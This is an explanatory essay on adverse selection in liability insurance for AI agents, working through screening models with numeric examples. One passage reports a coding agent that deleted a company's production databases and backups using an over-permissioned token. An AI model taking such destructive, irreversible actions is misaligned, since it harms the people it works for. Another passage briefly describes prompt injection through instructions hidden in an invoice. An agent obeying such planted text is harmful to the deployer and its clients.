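# Adverse selection in liability insurance for AI agents

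## Liability cover for AI agents and the problem of selection

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs that a business owes when it harms someone else. A few insurers now cover harm that AI agents cause, while many others are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Economists have worried since the 1970s about insurance markets in which buyers know more about their own risk than sellers do. If insurers charge everyone the same price, safer buyers may decide they are overpaying and leave, while riskier ones stay. This process, called adverse selection, affects whether insurers can cover AI agents at a stable price.

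*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that takes high-level instructions in ordinary language, plans how to carry them out, and acts with little or no human oversight. It may place orders, move money or change software. The deployer is the company that uses the agent in its business, and the developer is the company that builds the agent or its underlying model. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the co-authors include people at universities, other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

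### From an error to a claim

Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an AI agent pay its clients' bills, up to $5,000 per payment. Over one weekend the agent pays a supplier for forty invoices of $4,000 each that a client had disputed. The supplier goes bankrupt on Monday, and the client loses $160,000.

An AI agent can cause a loss without exceeding its limits. Hinton (2026), in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, reports an illustration from an executive at Shufti, a company that sells identity checks for agents, in which an agent with authority up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to send. Real losses have happened in the same way. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, that deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine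 seconds in April 2026. Nobody had attacked the company, and the agent used an access token that carried too many permissions.

PocketOS lost its own data, which insurers call a first-party loss. The bookkeeper's case involves liability because the money belonged to a client, who can sue.

The client cannot sue the agent. As Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents are not legal persons anywhere, and the law attributes what they do to the people or companies behind them. It is less clear which company would be liable. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the possible claims under American law, of which negligence is the most ordinary. The client would have to prove that the bookkeeper failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Courts are unlikely to find it careless merely to use an agent for a task,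 so the argument would depend on details, such as why the ceiling was $5,000 and whether anyone looked at the weekend's payments. The client would presumably also sue for breach of its contract with the firm.

A client could hold the developer liable under products liability law if it can show a defect in the agent's design or warnings. But that law applies to sellers of products, and may not cover a developer that sells its agent as a service. When Weil and colleagues wrote, no court had applied vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, to an AI agent, though it seems a natural fit. They could not say who would count as the employer when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. Courts may be willing to hold companies other than the deployer liable. Li reports that in July 2024 a California court let a discrimination case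 against Workday, which makes hiring software, go forward on the view that both Workday and the employer using its software could be directly liable.

The bookkeeper will want the developer to share the cost. Insurers expect deployers to blame the developer, and developers to reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The contract may settle the dispute before a court does. According to the CSIS policy paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. If the bookkeeper paid $6,000 last year to a developer with the same clause, the bookkeeper must cover the other $154,000. If the bookkeeper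 is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay, the client bears that loss instead. A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance, since its premiums would protect money it does not have.

### Which policy pays

Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and network outages, and insurers wrote most of it with a specific security event in mind. An agent can cause a loss without any such event by using access its owner deliberately gave it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The bookkeeper might have a stronger claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The bookkeeper could then argue that someone had gained unauthorised access to its systems. Whether that argument would succeed depends on contested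 policy wording (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, pays for mistakes in the services a firm sells. It is probably the bookkeeper's best chance of being covered, because paying bills is the service it sold. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, so it is of little use for lost money. A company generally needs a separate crime policy to cover lost financial assets. CSIS says most companies do not carry one, and the loss in this case did not involve a crime.

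Even a policy written for AI agents leaves room for dispute when the agent has kept to its permissions. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the triggers of one such policy, which went on sale in the United States in November 2026. They include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, or producing inaccurate outputs. The bookkeeper's agent stayed within its scope and needed no approval, so the claim would have to rest on inaccuracy or one of the other broad triggers.

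Cowbell's policy is affirmative cover, which means it expressly covers losses AI causes. If the bookkeeper's professional liability policy neither names nor excludes such losses, it gives silent cover, and the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI losses from a policy, to several older lines of insurance.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think warnings about this exposure are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. Whatever the true share, silent cover complicates any study of selection because it competes with affirmative cover. A deployer that expects its existing policy to pay has little reason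 to buy a new one, however safe or risky its agent is.

### How an insurer sets the price

An insurer sells to a pool, a set of policyholders who face the same price rule and whose premiums pay one another's claims. The price starts from the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of a policyholder's insured claims. Trout and colleagues build it from three numbers: how often the agent fails per unit of use, how much the deployer uses it, and what a failure costs. Suppose that bookkeepers' agents make one costly error in every 500,000 payments, that a typical firm makes 10,000 payments a year, and that an error costs $100,000 on average. Then:

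expected loss = (1 / 500,000) × 10,000 × $100,000 = $2,000 a year

Their formula then adjusts this figure for the system's design and the sector where it is used. It also adds an amount for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause, such as a fault in a widely used model, produces many claims at once.

An insurer that charged only the expected loss of $2,000 could not stay in business, because it must also pay staff and brokers, hold capital against bad years and make a profit. The part of the premium that covers these things is called the loading. If the loading takes a third of each premium, the premium is $2,000 / (1 − 1/3) = $3,000. A firm that could not survive a $100,000 loss may gladly pay that. A firm with ample reserves may prefer to keep the $3,000 and bear the risk itself, so some firms go without insurance even when nobody is hiding information.

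The insurer's share of a loss depends on two terms in the contract. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually over a year. The deductible is what the policyholder pays before the insurer pays. With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay $150,000 of the bookkeeper's $160,000. Many policies also contain a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. Salangsang gives the example of $5 million in cover that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. With a $50,000 sublimit, the bookkeeper would have to pay $110,000 itself.

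### Adverse selection and moral hazard

The $3,000 premium is based on an average, and most firms' expected losses differ from it. A second bookkeeping firm might have an employee approve every payment and have an expected loss of only $500. If the insurer cannot tell the two firms apart, it charges both $3,000. The careful firm would be paying six times its expected loss, and may well decide not to buy cover. This is adverse selection, in which riskier buyers take more insurance than safer ones at the same price because they know something that the insurer does not know or is not legally allowed to use. As careful firms leave, the average loss among the rest rises and the insurer has to raise the price, which may drive out more of them. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can stop partway or continue until almost nobody buys.

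Moral hazard arises after the sale, when having insurance raises the buyer's risk. Suppose the careful bookkeeper does buy the policy, and then moves the employee who approved payments to other work because the insurer would now bear most of any loss. In adverse selection, the difference in risk exists before anyone buys and determines who buys.

Adverse selection and moral hazard are easy to confuse in data because both leave insured companies with more losses than uninsured ones, but they need different remedies. Deductibles and monitoring counter moral hazard by giving the policyholder a reason to keep taking care. To counter adverse selection, the insurer needs better information at the time of sale so that it can charge the two bookkeepers different prices for their different habits, which insurers call risk classification.

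### What deployers know that insurers do not

A deployer knows which accounts its agent can reach, how much the agent can spend, and whether it acts or only recommends. An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a deployer and at what price, would have wanted to know about the PocketOS token but could not have learned of it from the company's revenue or headcount.

The deployer also knows whether human reviewers actually check the agent's work. An application form may record that an employee approves large payments, but only the firm can see that the employee approves hundreds at a time and has never refused one. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often reviewers override the agent, which is much harder to answer with a vague assurance. They also suggest asking about near misses, since a wrong payment that someone catches produces no claim and outsiders may never hear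 of it.

A company that buys cover for a small trial may already plan to use the agent on every account by the summer, or to replace its underlying model. Trout and colleagues, citing what they call anecdotal data from the underwriting company's partners, report that AI use typically jumps when customers move from a pilot to full production.

Insurers could ask about all of this, but mostly they have not. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. CSIS quotes its conclusion that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it. Questionnaires would help only partly. Trout and colleagues observe that applicants often answer them wrongly, either by mistake or on purpose, and that a deployer's risk can change a good deal before the policy is renewed.

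To illustrate what an insurer may miss, Trout and colleagues imagine two voice agents that give customers financial advice. The agents look much alike from outside, but one has robust output filters and a proper procedure for human oversight while the other has neither, so the remaining risk is very different. They give no figures for this hypothetical case. As evidence that safeguards can matter this much, they cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were similar in capability and age, apparently because their safeguards differed.

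The experiment supports the claim that similar systems can carry different risks, at least for copyright. But outsiders found the difference by testing, and an insurer can adjust its premiums for any difference that outsiders can test for. Differences among deployers lead to adverse selection only where the insurer cannot see them or is not allowed to act on them.

Deployers may also not know their own risk well. CSIS holds that the insured knows more about its own deployment than the insurer ever can. This is probably true of the facts, but a firm can know the facts without knowing how likely a loss is. The bookkeeper knows that its ceiling is $5,000 and that nobody works at weekends, but it may have no idea whether that means one disaster in five years or one in fifty. An insurer with claims from a thousand bookkeepers might judge better. In a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite,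 only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, which gives little reason to think that most have measured their own risk. Careful firms will leave a pool over being overcharged only if they realise that they are more careful than the others.

### Three ways the market could go

The market could be stable, with careful and careless deployers both staying insured at premiums that cover the claims. This could happen if insurers can tell the two groups apart, or if careful deployers value insurance enough to pay slightly more than their own risk justifies.

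Careful deployers could instead drop their cover, leaving only the risky buyers. Claims per remaining policyholder would rise, and premiums would then rise too.

Insurers could instead withdraw for reasons unrelated to who buys cover. Salangsang reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry can absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims that stem from one AI provider's error. By Trout and colleagues' count, three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so such an error is easy to imagine, and it would affect careful and careless bookkeepers alike. Claims Journal adds that insurers have little history of AI claims to use in setting prices.

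Withdrawal and severe adverse selection can look the same from outside, because both can leave little cover on sale at high prices. The current retreat of insurers is therefore not enough to support CSIS's claim that the prediction of selection theory is "now playing out in AI". The same paper gives two separate reasons why AI fails the industry's usual test of insurability, namely the size of a possible correlated loss and the lack of any settled figure for an average one. Either could make insurers pull back even if they could inspect every deployer's safeguards. Leung and colleagues treat an exclusion as the insurer's choice and not as proof that a risk is uninsurable, since other insurers cover many of the same perils. Evidence of selection would have to show who goes without cover, and in particular whether the deployers that turn it down have fewer losses than the ones that buy it.

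## What screening theory says about when an insurance market collapses

Economists model adverse selection in two main ways. The simpler models fix the policy, so insurers compete only on price, and safe buyers who find the price too high go without insurance. Other models let insurers decide how much cover each policy gives, so they can screen buyers by offering several policies and learning about each buyer from the policy they choose. Safe buyers then usually stay insured, but with much less cover than they want.

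### One policy at one price

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, began with used cars. Suppose car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands, but buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay only 0.75 for it. At a price of 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars also refuse to sell, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. Whatever the price, buyers will pay only three-quarters of it for the average car on offer, so nobody trades.

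In insurance, the buyer knows the quality of the risk, and a rising price drives out the lowest-risk buyers. Suppose 100 firms use AI agents and fall into five groups of 20, with expected losses of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year per firm. Each firm knows its own group, but insurers do not. Each will pay up to 10% more than its expected loss for insurance. For now there is no loading, so the insurer charges the average expected loss of the firms that buy.

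With all 100 firms in the pool, the price is $60,000. The two safest groups would pay at most $22,000 and $44,000, so they leave, which raises the average loss among the other 60 firms to $80,000. At that price, the $60,000 group leaves too, because it would pay only $66,000. The average rises to $90,000, just above the $88,000 that the next group would pay, so only the 20 riskiest firms remain, at a price of $100,000.

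If firms will pay 25% above their expected loss, the unravelling stops sooner. The $80,000 group will now pay up to $100,000, so 40 firms stay insured at $90,000 each. At 100%, only the safest group leaves, and 80 firms stay at $70,000. A group stays if it is willing to pay the average loss of its own members and everyone riskier, which gives a threshold for each group:

| Group's expected loss | Average loss of this group and all riskier ones | Extra it must be willing to pay |
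|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60,000 | 200% |
| $40,000 | $70,000 | 75% |
| $60,000 | $80,000 | 33% |
| $80,000 | $90,000 | 12.5% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |

The thresholds depend on how much the firms differ. If the five expected losses ran from $50,000 to $70,000 in steps of $5,000, the average would still be $60,000, but firms willing to pay 20% more than their expected losses would all stay insured. Predicting a collapse therefore requires knowing how large the hidden differences in risk are compared with the extra amount buyers will pay for protection.

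Fewer firms buy when the insurer adds a loading, or markup, to the average loss. Suppose again that firms will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss, and that the loading is 20%. If the insurer could charge each firm its own expected loss plus 20%, all 100 would buy. At a single price, only the riskiest 20 buy, at $120,000 each, compared with 40 without the loading.

*Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) presents this reasoning with two curves. The demand curve gives the number of buyers at each price, and the average-cost curve gives what those buyers cost the insurer on average. The market settles where the curves cross. If average cost is above demand everywhere, nobody buys, even if each buyer values cover at more than it would cost to provide.

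The curves also measure the damage. In the 25% case without loading, the 60 firms that drop out together lose $600,000 a year, because each values cover at 25% more than it costs to provide. A government could bring them all back with a subsidy of $35,000 per policy, the gap between the $60,000 average cost and the $25,000 that the safest group would pay. Most of that money would go to firms that would have bought cover anyway or whose losses far exceed what they pay.

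Akerlof's main insurance example was Americans over 65, who had great difficulty buying medical cover. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The survey's figures on medical expenses fit the theory less well. Insured men over 65 had average expenses of $70, while uninsured men had $80. If the sickest men had been the most eager to buy insurance, the insured should have had higher expenses. Akerlof was tempted to conclude that insurers were wary of older customers. That wariness would be a decision by sellers and, like insurers' retreat from AI, could have several causes.

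### When insurers also choose the amount of cover

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) let insurers offer different policies by setting both the price and the amount of cover. Buyers know their own chance of a loss but insurers do not, and each buyer may hold only one policy. New insurers can enter freely. Insurers care only about average profit, on the grounds that losses even out across many policyholders. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that this assumption leaves out risks such as war, flood and plague, which hit many policyholders together. It also leaves out accumulation risk in AI, so we cannot use their theory to predict whether that risk will make insurers withdraw.

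Suppose there are two kinds of deployer, careless and careful. Each has wealth of 100 and faces a possible loss of 64, in thousands of dollars. The chance of the loss in a year is 0.5 for careless firms and 0.2 for careful ones. A firm's utility, the value it puts on its final wealth, is the square root of that wealth, so utility is 10 without a loss and 6 with one. Each extra dollar matters less to a richer firm, which makes the firms risk-averse and willing to pay more than their expected loss to remove the risk.

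An uninsured careless firm has an average utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the same as from a certain wealth of 64. Full cover priced at its expected loss of 32 would leave it with 68 for certain, so it would buy. An uninsured careful firm has an average utility of 9.2, the same as from a certain wealth of 84.64. Full cover priced at its expected loss of 12.8 would leave it with 87.2, so it would also buy.

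If insurers could tell the firms apart, they would sell full cover to both kinds at these prices. Because they cannot, every careless firm would ask for the policy meant for careful firms, at 12.8. If insurers could sell only full cover and half the firms were careless, the price would be 22.4. A careful firm would pay at most 15.36, so it would go uninsured, as in Akerlof's model.

Now let an insurer offer a smaller policy at the careful firms' rate of 20 cents per dollar of cover. A careless firm can buy it too, but it would then have to give up full cover at 50 cents per dollar. If the small policy is small enough, the careless firm prefers full cover. The largest policy that it will not copy, with cover of q, makes it indifferent between the two:

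0.5 × √(100 − 0.2q) + 0.5 × √(36 + 0.8q) = √68

The solution is about 9.2, so careful firms insure 9.2 of their 64 loss for a premium of about 1.8, while careless firms insure their whole loss for 32. A careful firm could afford more cover at its own rate, but no insurer can sell it more without also attracting careless firms.

The small policy is worth about 0.8 in certain wealth to a careful firm, while full cover at a fair price would have been worth 2.6. The careless firms gain nothing from the careful firms' loss, because they get the same policy they would have had if careful firms did not exist. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if risky buyers admitted they were risky, some buyers would be better off and none would be worse off.

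For AI cover, screening theory predicts that careful deployers would buy cheap policies with low limits, while careless ones would pay high rates for full protection. The low sublimits that some insurers already put on AI losses loosely fit this prediction, but an insurer worried about accumulation would also set low limits. To tell the two explanations apart, one would check whether insurers also sell higher limits at a higher rate per dollar of cover, and whether the firms that choose them have more losses.

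Selection can also affect what insurers offer without visibly sorting buyers. *Selection in Health Insurance Markets and Its Policy Remedies* (Geruso and Layton, 2017) describes two insurers that sell identical health plans with poor cancer cover, because each fears that improving its plan would attract expensive patients. Sick and healthy people divide evenly between the plans, so comparing their customers would not reveal the selection, yet nobody can buy good cancer cover. Insurers of AI agents could similarly all exclude the kind of failure that their riskiest applicants worry about most.

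### Why there may be no stable outcome

Rothschild and Stiglitz call a set of policies an equilibrium if none of them loses money and no insurer could profitably add another, taking its rivals' offers as given. A single policy bought by both careful and careless firms can never be an equilibrium. Suppose only 5% of firms are careless and every firm has full cover at the average cost of 13.76. A rival offers slightly less cover, 60, for 12.7. Careful firms switch because they value the lower price more than the extra cover. Careless firms expect to need the extra cover more often, so they stay. The rival pays out an average of 12 per policy and makes a profit, while the original insurer is left with customers who cost it an average of 32 each.

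That leaves the separate policies described above, which give careless firms full cover and careful firms cover of 9.2. When few firms are careless, another insurer can profitably replace these too by offering everyone full cover for 14, slightly more than the average cost. Careful firms would switch because they would have 86 for certain, while their small policy is worth only 85.4 to them. Careless firms would also switch, since they would pay 14 instead of 32. But everyone would then have the same policy again, and a rival could again attract the careful firms.

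In this example, an insurer can destabilise the separate policies by offering everyone full cover if fewer than about 9% of firms are careless, or by offering everyone partial cover if fewer than about 13% are. If it may sell two policies and use the profit on one to pay for losses on the other, it can destabilise them up to about 18%. Above that share, the separate policies are stable, because careful firms would have to subsidise too many careless ones.

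This model is therefore unstable when there are only a few bad risks, or when the two kinds of firm have similar risks. Rothschild and Stiglitz also report a result by the economist John Riley that there is never an equilibrium if loss probabilities vary continuously across otherwise identical buyers, because some buyers will always be close enough in risk for an insurer to gain by pooling them.

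When a market has no equilibrium, no set of policies would last if every insurer assumed its rivals would not react. This does not mean that firms would go without insurance. Real insurers might keep redesigning their policies, or they might learn to expect their rivals to react.

### When no policy can be sold at all

In the five-group example, the riskiest firms always stayed insured because they had no riskier firms to subsidise, so without loading they could always get a fair price. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, worked out when no insurer can sell any policy, large or small, even to the riskiest applicants, without losing money. Hendren wanted to explain why insurers reject some applicants instead of charging them more.

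Let w be a firm's wealth, l the size of its possible loss and p its own probability of suffering it. A is the average probability among all firms at least as risky as this one, and u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. There can be no trade if and only if, for every p in the population below 1,

p/(1 − p) × u′(w − l)/u′(w) ≤ A/(1 − A)

The left side is the most that a firm with risk p would give up in a year without a loss to get its first dollar of cover in a year with one. Every firm at least as risky would want the same policy, so the right side is what the insurer must charge to break even on the whole group. The market disappears when no firm will pay the average cost of covering itself and all riskier firms.

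The ratio u′(w − l)/u′(w) measures how badly firms want insurance. With wealth of 100, a loss of 64 and square-root utility, it is 10/6, or about 1.67, so a firm would pay up to 67% above its fair rate for a first dollar of cover. Whether that is enough to sustain a market depends on how loss probabilities vary across firms. Hendren shows that if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers must be willing to pay 100% above their fair rate. No policy would sell in this example because the firms would pay at most 67% extra.

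The condition can hold only if some buyers are almost certain to have a loss. Otherwise the riskiest buyers could get full cover at a fair price, as the careless firms do in the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Hendren doubts that this restriction matters much in practice, because setting up a policy costs money and each one therefore has to attract a reasonable share of buyers. Once the model includes that requirement, the market can disappear without any near-certain losses. Insurers can also use deductibles to exclude the small errors that a busy agent is almost sure to make in a year.

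"Unravelling" can mean either Akerlof's vanishing market or Rothschild and Stiglitz's missing equilibrium. *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014) proves that the two cannot happen together. If no buyer will subsidise worse risks to get more cover, no insurer can gain by offering a policy, so the absence of insurance is a stable outcome. If some buyers will, the market does not vanish, but insurers can use that willingness to keep winning buyers away from one another with new offers.

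If careless firms in the example were certain to have the loss, and careful firms still had a 0.2 chance of it, the outcome would depend on the share of careless firms. If more than about 12% of firms were careless, the condition would hold and nobody would buy. If fewer were, careful firms would pay for some pooled cover, and there would be no equilibrium. Hendren shows that one of these two outcomes must occur whenever some buyers are certain to have a loss or loss probabilities vary continuously over some range. The pair of policies that Rothschild and Stiglitz derived then never appears, so deployers might not sort themselves into high and low limits as cleanly as the two-type example suggests.

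### Changing the rules of competition

Economists have tried to restore an equilibrium by changing what insurers expect of one another. Charles Wilson suggested that an insurer considering a new policy should expect its rivals to withdraw any policies that the new one would make unprofitable. Suppose again that 5% of firms are careless, with a 0.5 chance of loss, and that all firms buy the same policy. If a rival insurer lures away the careful firms, that policy becomes unprofitable and its seller withdraws it. The careless firms then move to the rival too, and the rival loses money. Because the rival expects this, it doesn't enter, and the single policy survives in the form that careful firms like best.

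Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence developed versions of the model in which an insurer can sell several policies and make a loss on some. Careful firms then pay a little extra to make the full-cover policy cheaper, which gives careless firms less reason to copy them, so insurers can sell careful firms more cover. *Modeling Insurance Markets* (Hendren 2015) explains that this arrangement is protected from rivals because insurers can withdraw loss-making policies. In the example, careful firms buy 48 of cover for about 10.3. A rival could offer them the same cover for 10 and make a profit if only careful firms bought it, since each would cost it 9.6. But the original insurer would then drop its loss-making policy, the careless firms would move to the rival, and the rival's average cost would rise to 10.3, more than the price it charges.

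Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection*, take a different approach, in which every policy must break even. To decide which policies exist, they imagine the price of an unsold policy falling until someone wants it. Insurers offer the policy only if those first buyers would pay more than they cost. An unsold policy has no buyers and therefore no average cost. To give it one, they add a few imaginary customers who buy every policy and never claim, then let their number shrink to zero. Such an equilibrium always exists when costs have an upper limit, and it matches Rothschild and Stiglitz's wherever theirs exists.

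With 5% careless firms, the predictions are far apart (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Assumption about insurers | Careless firms buy | Careful firms buy |
|---|---|---|
| They take rivals' offers as fixed (Rothschild and Stiglitz) | No stable outcome | No stable outcome |
| They expect rivals to drop losing policies, and each sells one policy (Wilson) | 49 of cover for 10.6 | The same policy |
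| They expect rivals to drop losing policies, and each may sell several (Miyazaki, Wilson and Spence) | 64 of cover for 18.5 | 48 of cover for 10.3 |
| Every policy must pay for itself (Azevedo and Gottlieb) | 64 of cover for 32 | 9.2 of cover for 1.8 |

Once more than about 18% of firms are careless, all four theories give the same answer, shown in the bottom row. The choice of theory therefore matters most when bad risks are rare. Economists disagree about whether competing insurers can keep charging good customers extra to subsidise bad ones, not about the logic of the models. Hendren says that economists have no agreed model of competitive insurance markets and that this question should be settled with evidence.

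Rothschild and Stiglitz found it odd that Wilson's insurers react to a newcomer by dropping policies but never by adding them. They also thought it made sense for an insurer to anticipate its rivals' responses in a market with few sellers, but not in one with many. Picard (2009), in *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle*, showed that the policy's design can deter newcomers without insurers having to drop policies in response. If policyholders share in the insurer's results, through dividends or calls for extra premium, their terms automatically get worse when good risks leave. The bad risks then have a reason to follow, which discourages a rival from poaching the good ones. Picard's model always has an equilibrium, the one in the third row. Gemmo, Kubitza and Rothschild (2018), in *The Existence of the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence Equilibrium with Continuous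 Type Distributions*, proved that this equilibrium also exists when risk varies continuously.

Few insurers sell affirmative AI cover so far, so subsidies between customers may be easier to sustain now than after many competitors enter. If so, a stable early market would be weak evidence that the market will stay stable.

Azevedo and Gottlieb's approach also has a weakness, because a handful of very bad risks can greatly change the result. If firms with a 0.9 chance of loss are added to the example, however few, insurers must cut the 0.5 group's cover from 64 to about 3.2 to stop the new firms from copying that group. They must then cut careful firms' cover from 9.2 to about 0.9 to stop the 0.5 group from copying the careful firms. If the new firms are certain to have a loss, careful firms get no cover. It is hard to believe that one such applicant in a million could have this effect on a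 real market.

*Competitive Insurance Markets with Unbounded Cost* (Levy and Veiga, 2019) examines when the model is this fragile by letting the highest possible cost rise without limit and checking whether the predictions converge. They do if the benefit of insurance grows more than proportionally with a buyer's expected cost, as it may when costlier buyers also have much less predictable losses. Levy and Veiga think this is common in practice. When buyers differ only in their chance of a loss, as in the example above, the market always unravels. Insurers have too few AI claims to tell which case applies to deployers.

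Azevedo and Gottlieb also used this approach to simulate compulsory health insurance. A rule that everyone must have at least 60% of their costs covered led about 85% of people to buy exactly the minimum. The rule brought people who cost less to insure into the minimum policy, which lowered its price, and some people who previously had more cover switched down to it. Consumers still gained considerably overall. A law requiring deployers of AI agents to insure could similarly lead some of them to reduce their cover to the minimum.

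### When careful firms are the keener buyers

In all of these models, the riskiest firms are the most eager to insure, but this need not be true. A firm that worries about its agents may both supervise them closely and want insurance, while a reckless firm does neither. Economists call this advantageous selection. De Donder, Leroux and Salanié (2022), in *Advantageous selection without moral hazard (with an application to life care annuities)*, define it as selection in which a price rise drives out the buyers who are expensive to insure, lowering the average cost of those who remain. A price rise therefore doesn't set off a spiral.

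*Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) describes how a market can end up with too much insurance. People who are relaxed about risk take few precautions and have little interest in cover, but safer, more cautious customers keep premiums low enough to draw them in. A tax on insurance can drive the relaxed buyers out again and leave everyone better off. This result depends on the cost of issuing policies and handling claims, because without such costs it would always be worth insuring a risk-averse buyer.

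Suppose there are equal numbers of cautious and reckless firms, and that each policy costs $10,000 to administer. A cautious firm has expected claims of $30,000 and would pay up to $55,000 for cover. A reckless firm has expected claims of $50,000 and would pay up to $52,000. The average cost per policy, including administration, is $50,000, so both types of firm buy at that price. But a reckless firm's policy costs $60,000 to provide, which is $8,000 more than the firm would pay for it.

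Now the government taxes each policy at $13,000. Reckless firms stop buying insurance, and cautious firms pay $53,000, which is their own cost of $40,000 plus the tax. If the government shares the revenue equally among all the firms, each receives $6,500. Cautious firms are then $3,500 better off than before and reckless firms $4,500 better off, because nobody is paying for the wasteful policies any more.

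Advantageous selection seems quite plausible for AI. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance or supervise its agents, since it would not pay for most of the damage they cause. If many careless deployers are judgment-proof, the firms that buy AI cover will be safer than average. This might keep premiums down, but people harmed by uninsured firms would still struggle to collect damages.

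An insurer cannot identify either kind of selection just by watching how its average claims change with price. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* gives a case in which the riskiest people are the most eager to buy, yet average claims rise when the price falls. The new customers are safer than the existing ones, but the existing ones take less care when the price falls, and this moral hazard raises average claims enough to hide the adverse selection.

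### The assumptions that matter most

Adverse selection can collapse a market only if buyers know something about their risk that insurers do not. If the 100 deployers in the first example had no idea which group they were in, each would expect to lose $60,000 and would pay up to 10% more than that, or $66,000, for cover. All 100 would therefore buy at a premium of $60,000. The pool would unravel only as firms learned how safe they were. A new market could therefore look healthy for some years and then lose its safer customers as they built up their own loss records.

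Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their results still hold if buyers know only the average risk of people like themselves, such as those who drink before driving. The results can hold even if everyone believes they have the same risk, provided that safer people are also less worried about losses. In the AI market, for instance, large companies might have both better controls and enough money to bear a loss themselves. They would then buy less cover, making the pool riskier, even if no firm had estimated its own chance of a loss.

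Screening also requires that each buyer hold only one policy, or that insurers know about every policy a buyer holds. In the example, careful firms could buy only 9.2 of cover because a larger policy would have attracted careless firms. A careless firm that secretly bought seven of these policies from different insurers would have full cover for about 13, although the fair price for that firm is 32. Insurers try to prevent this with clauses that limit payment when another policy covers the same loss. Silent cover makes these clauses harder to apply to AI, because both insurers may be unsure whether a deployer's older policy would pay.

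When buyers can hold several policies, insurers lose much of their ability to screen, but adverse selection can still shut down the market. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2017) extended Hendren's reasoning in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* to such markets. A new insurer cannot make money if no buyer would pay more than the average cost of serving that buyer and everyone at least as keen to buy.

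Finally, buyers must dislike risk. This assumption is more natural for a family facing medical bills than for a company whose shareholders own many other companies and can absorb a loss in one of them. If firms were indifferent to risk, they would pay no more than their expected loss, so in the five-group example every group except the riskiest would leave. Companies also buy liability cover for other reasons, such as customers requiring it or the legal defence that comes with a policy. In these models, any such reason works like risk aversion because it raises what a firm will pay above its expected loss. The effect on the pool depends on whether the reason matters as much to careful firms as to careless ones.

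## What the models predict when safer systems get their own pool

An insurer that can identify safer deployers can give them their own pool. For example, ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company first tested the agent with simulated attacks, and the resulting certificate gave other insurers enough evidence to cover it. Such certificates also affect firms that lack them, and the size of the effect depends on whether safe firms were already buying insurance.

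### An accurate audit

The earlier example had 100 firms in five equal groups, with expected losses of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year, and no loading. If a free audit identifies the two safest groups without error, insurers can charge those 40 firms one price and the other 60, the residual pool, another.

If firms will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss, the three safest groups leave before the audit, and the remaining 40 firms pay $90,000 each. The certified firms have an average expected loss of $30,000, but the safest of them will pay at most $25,000, so they still go without cover. The other 20 certified firms buy it at $40,000. The audit therefore brings 20 firms back without changing the premium for the 40 that were already insured.

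If firms will pay up to 100% more, the old pool insures 80 of the 100 firms at $70,000 each. After the audit, both safe groups buy at $30,000, so all 100 firms are insured. But the price in the residual pool rises to $80,000, because the $40,000 group no longer helps to pay the riskier firms' claims. The 60 firms in that pool together pay $600,000 a year more than before.

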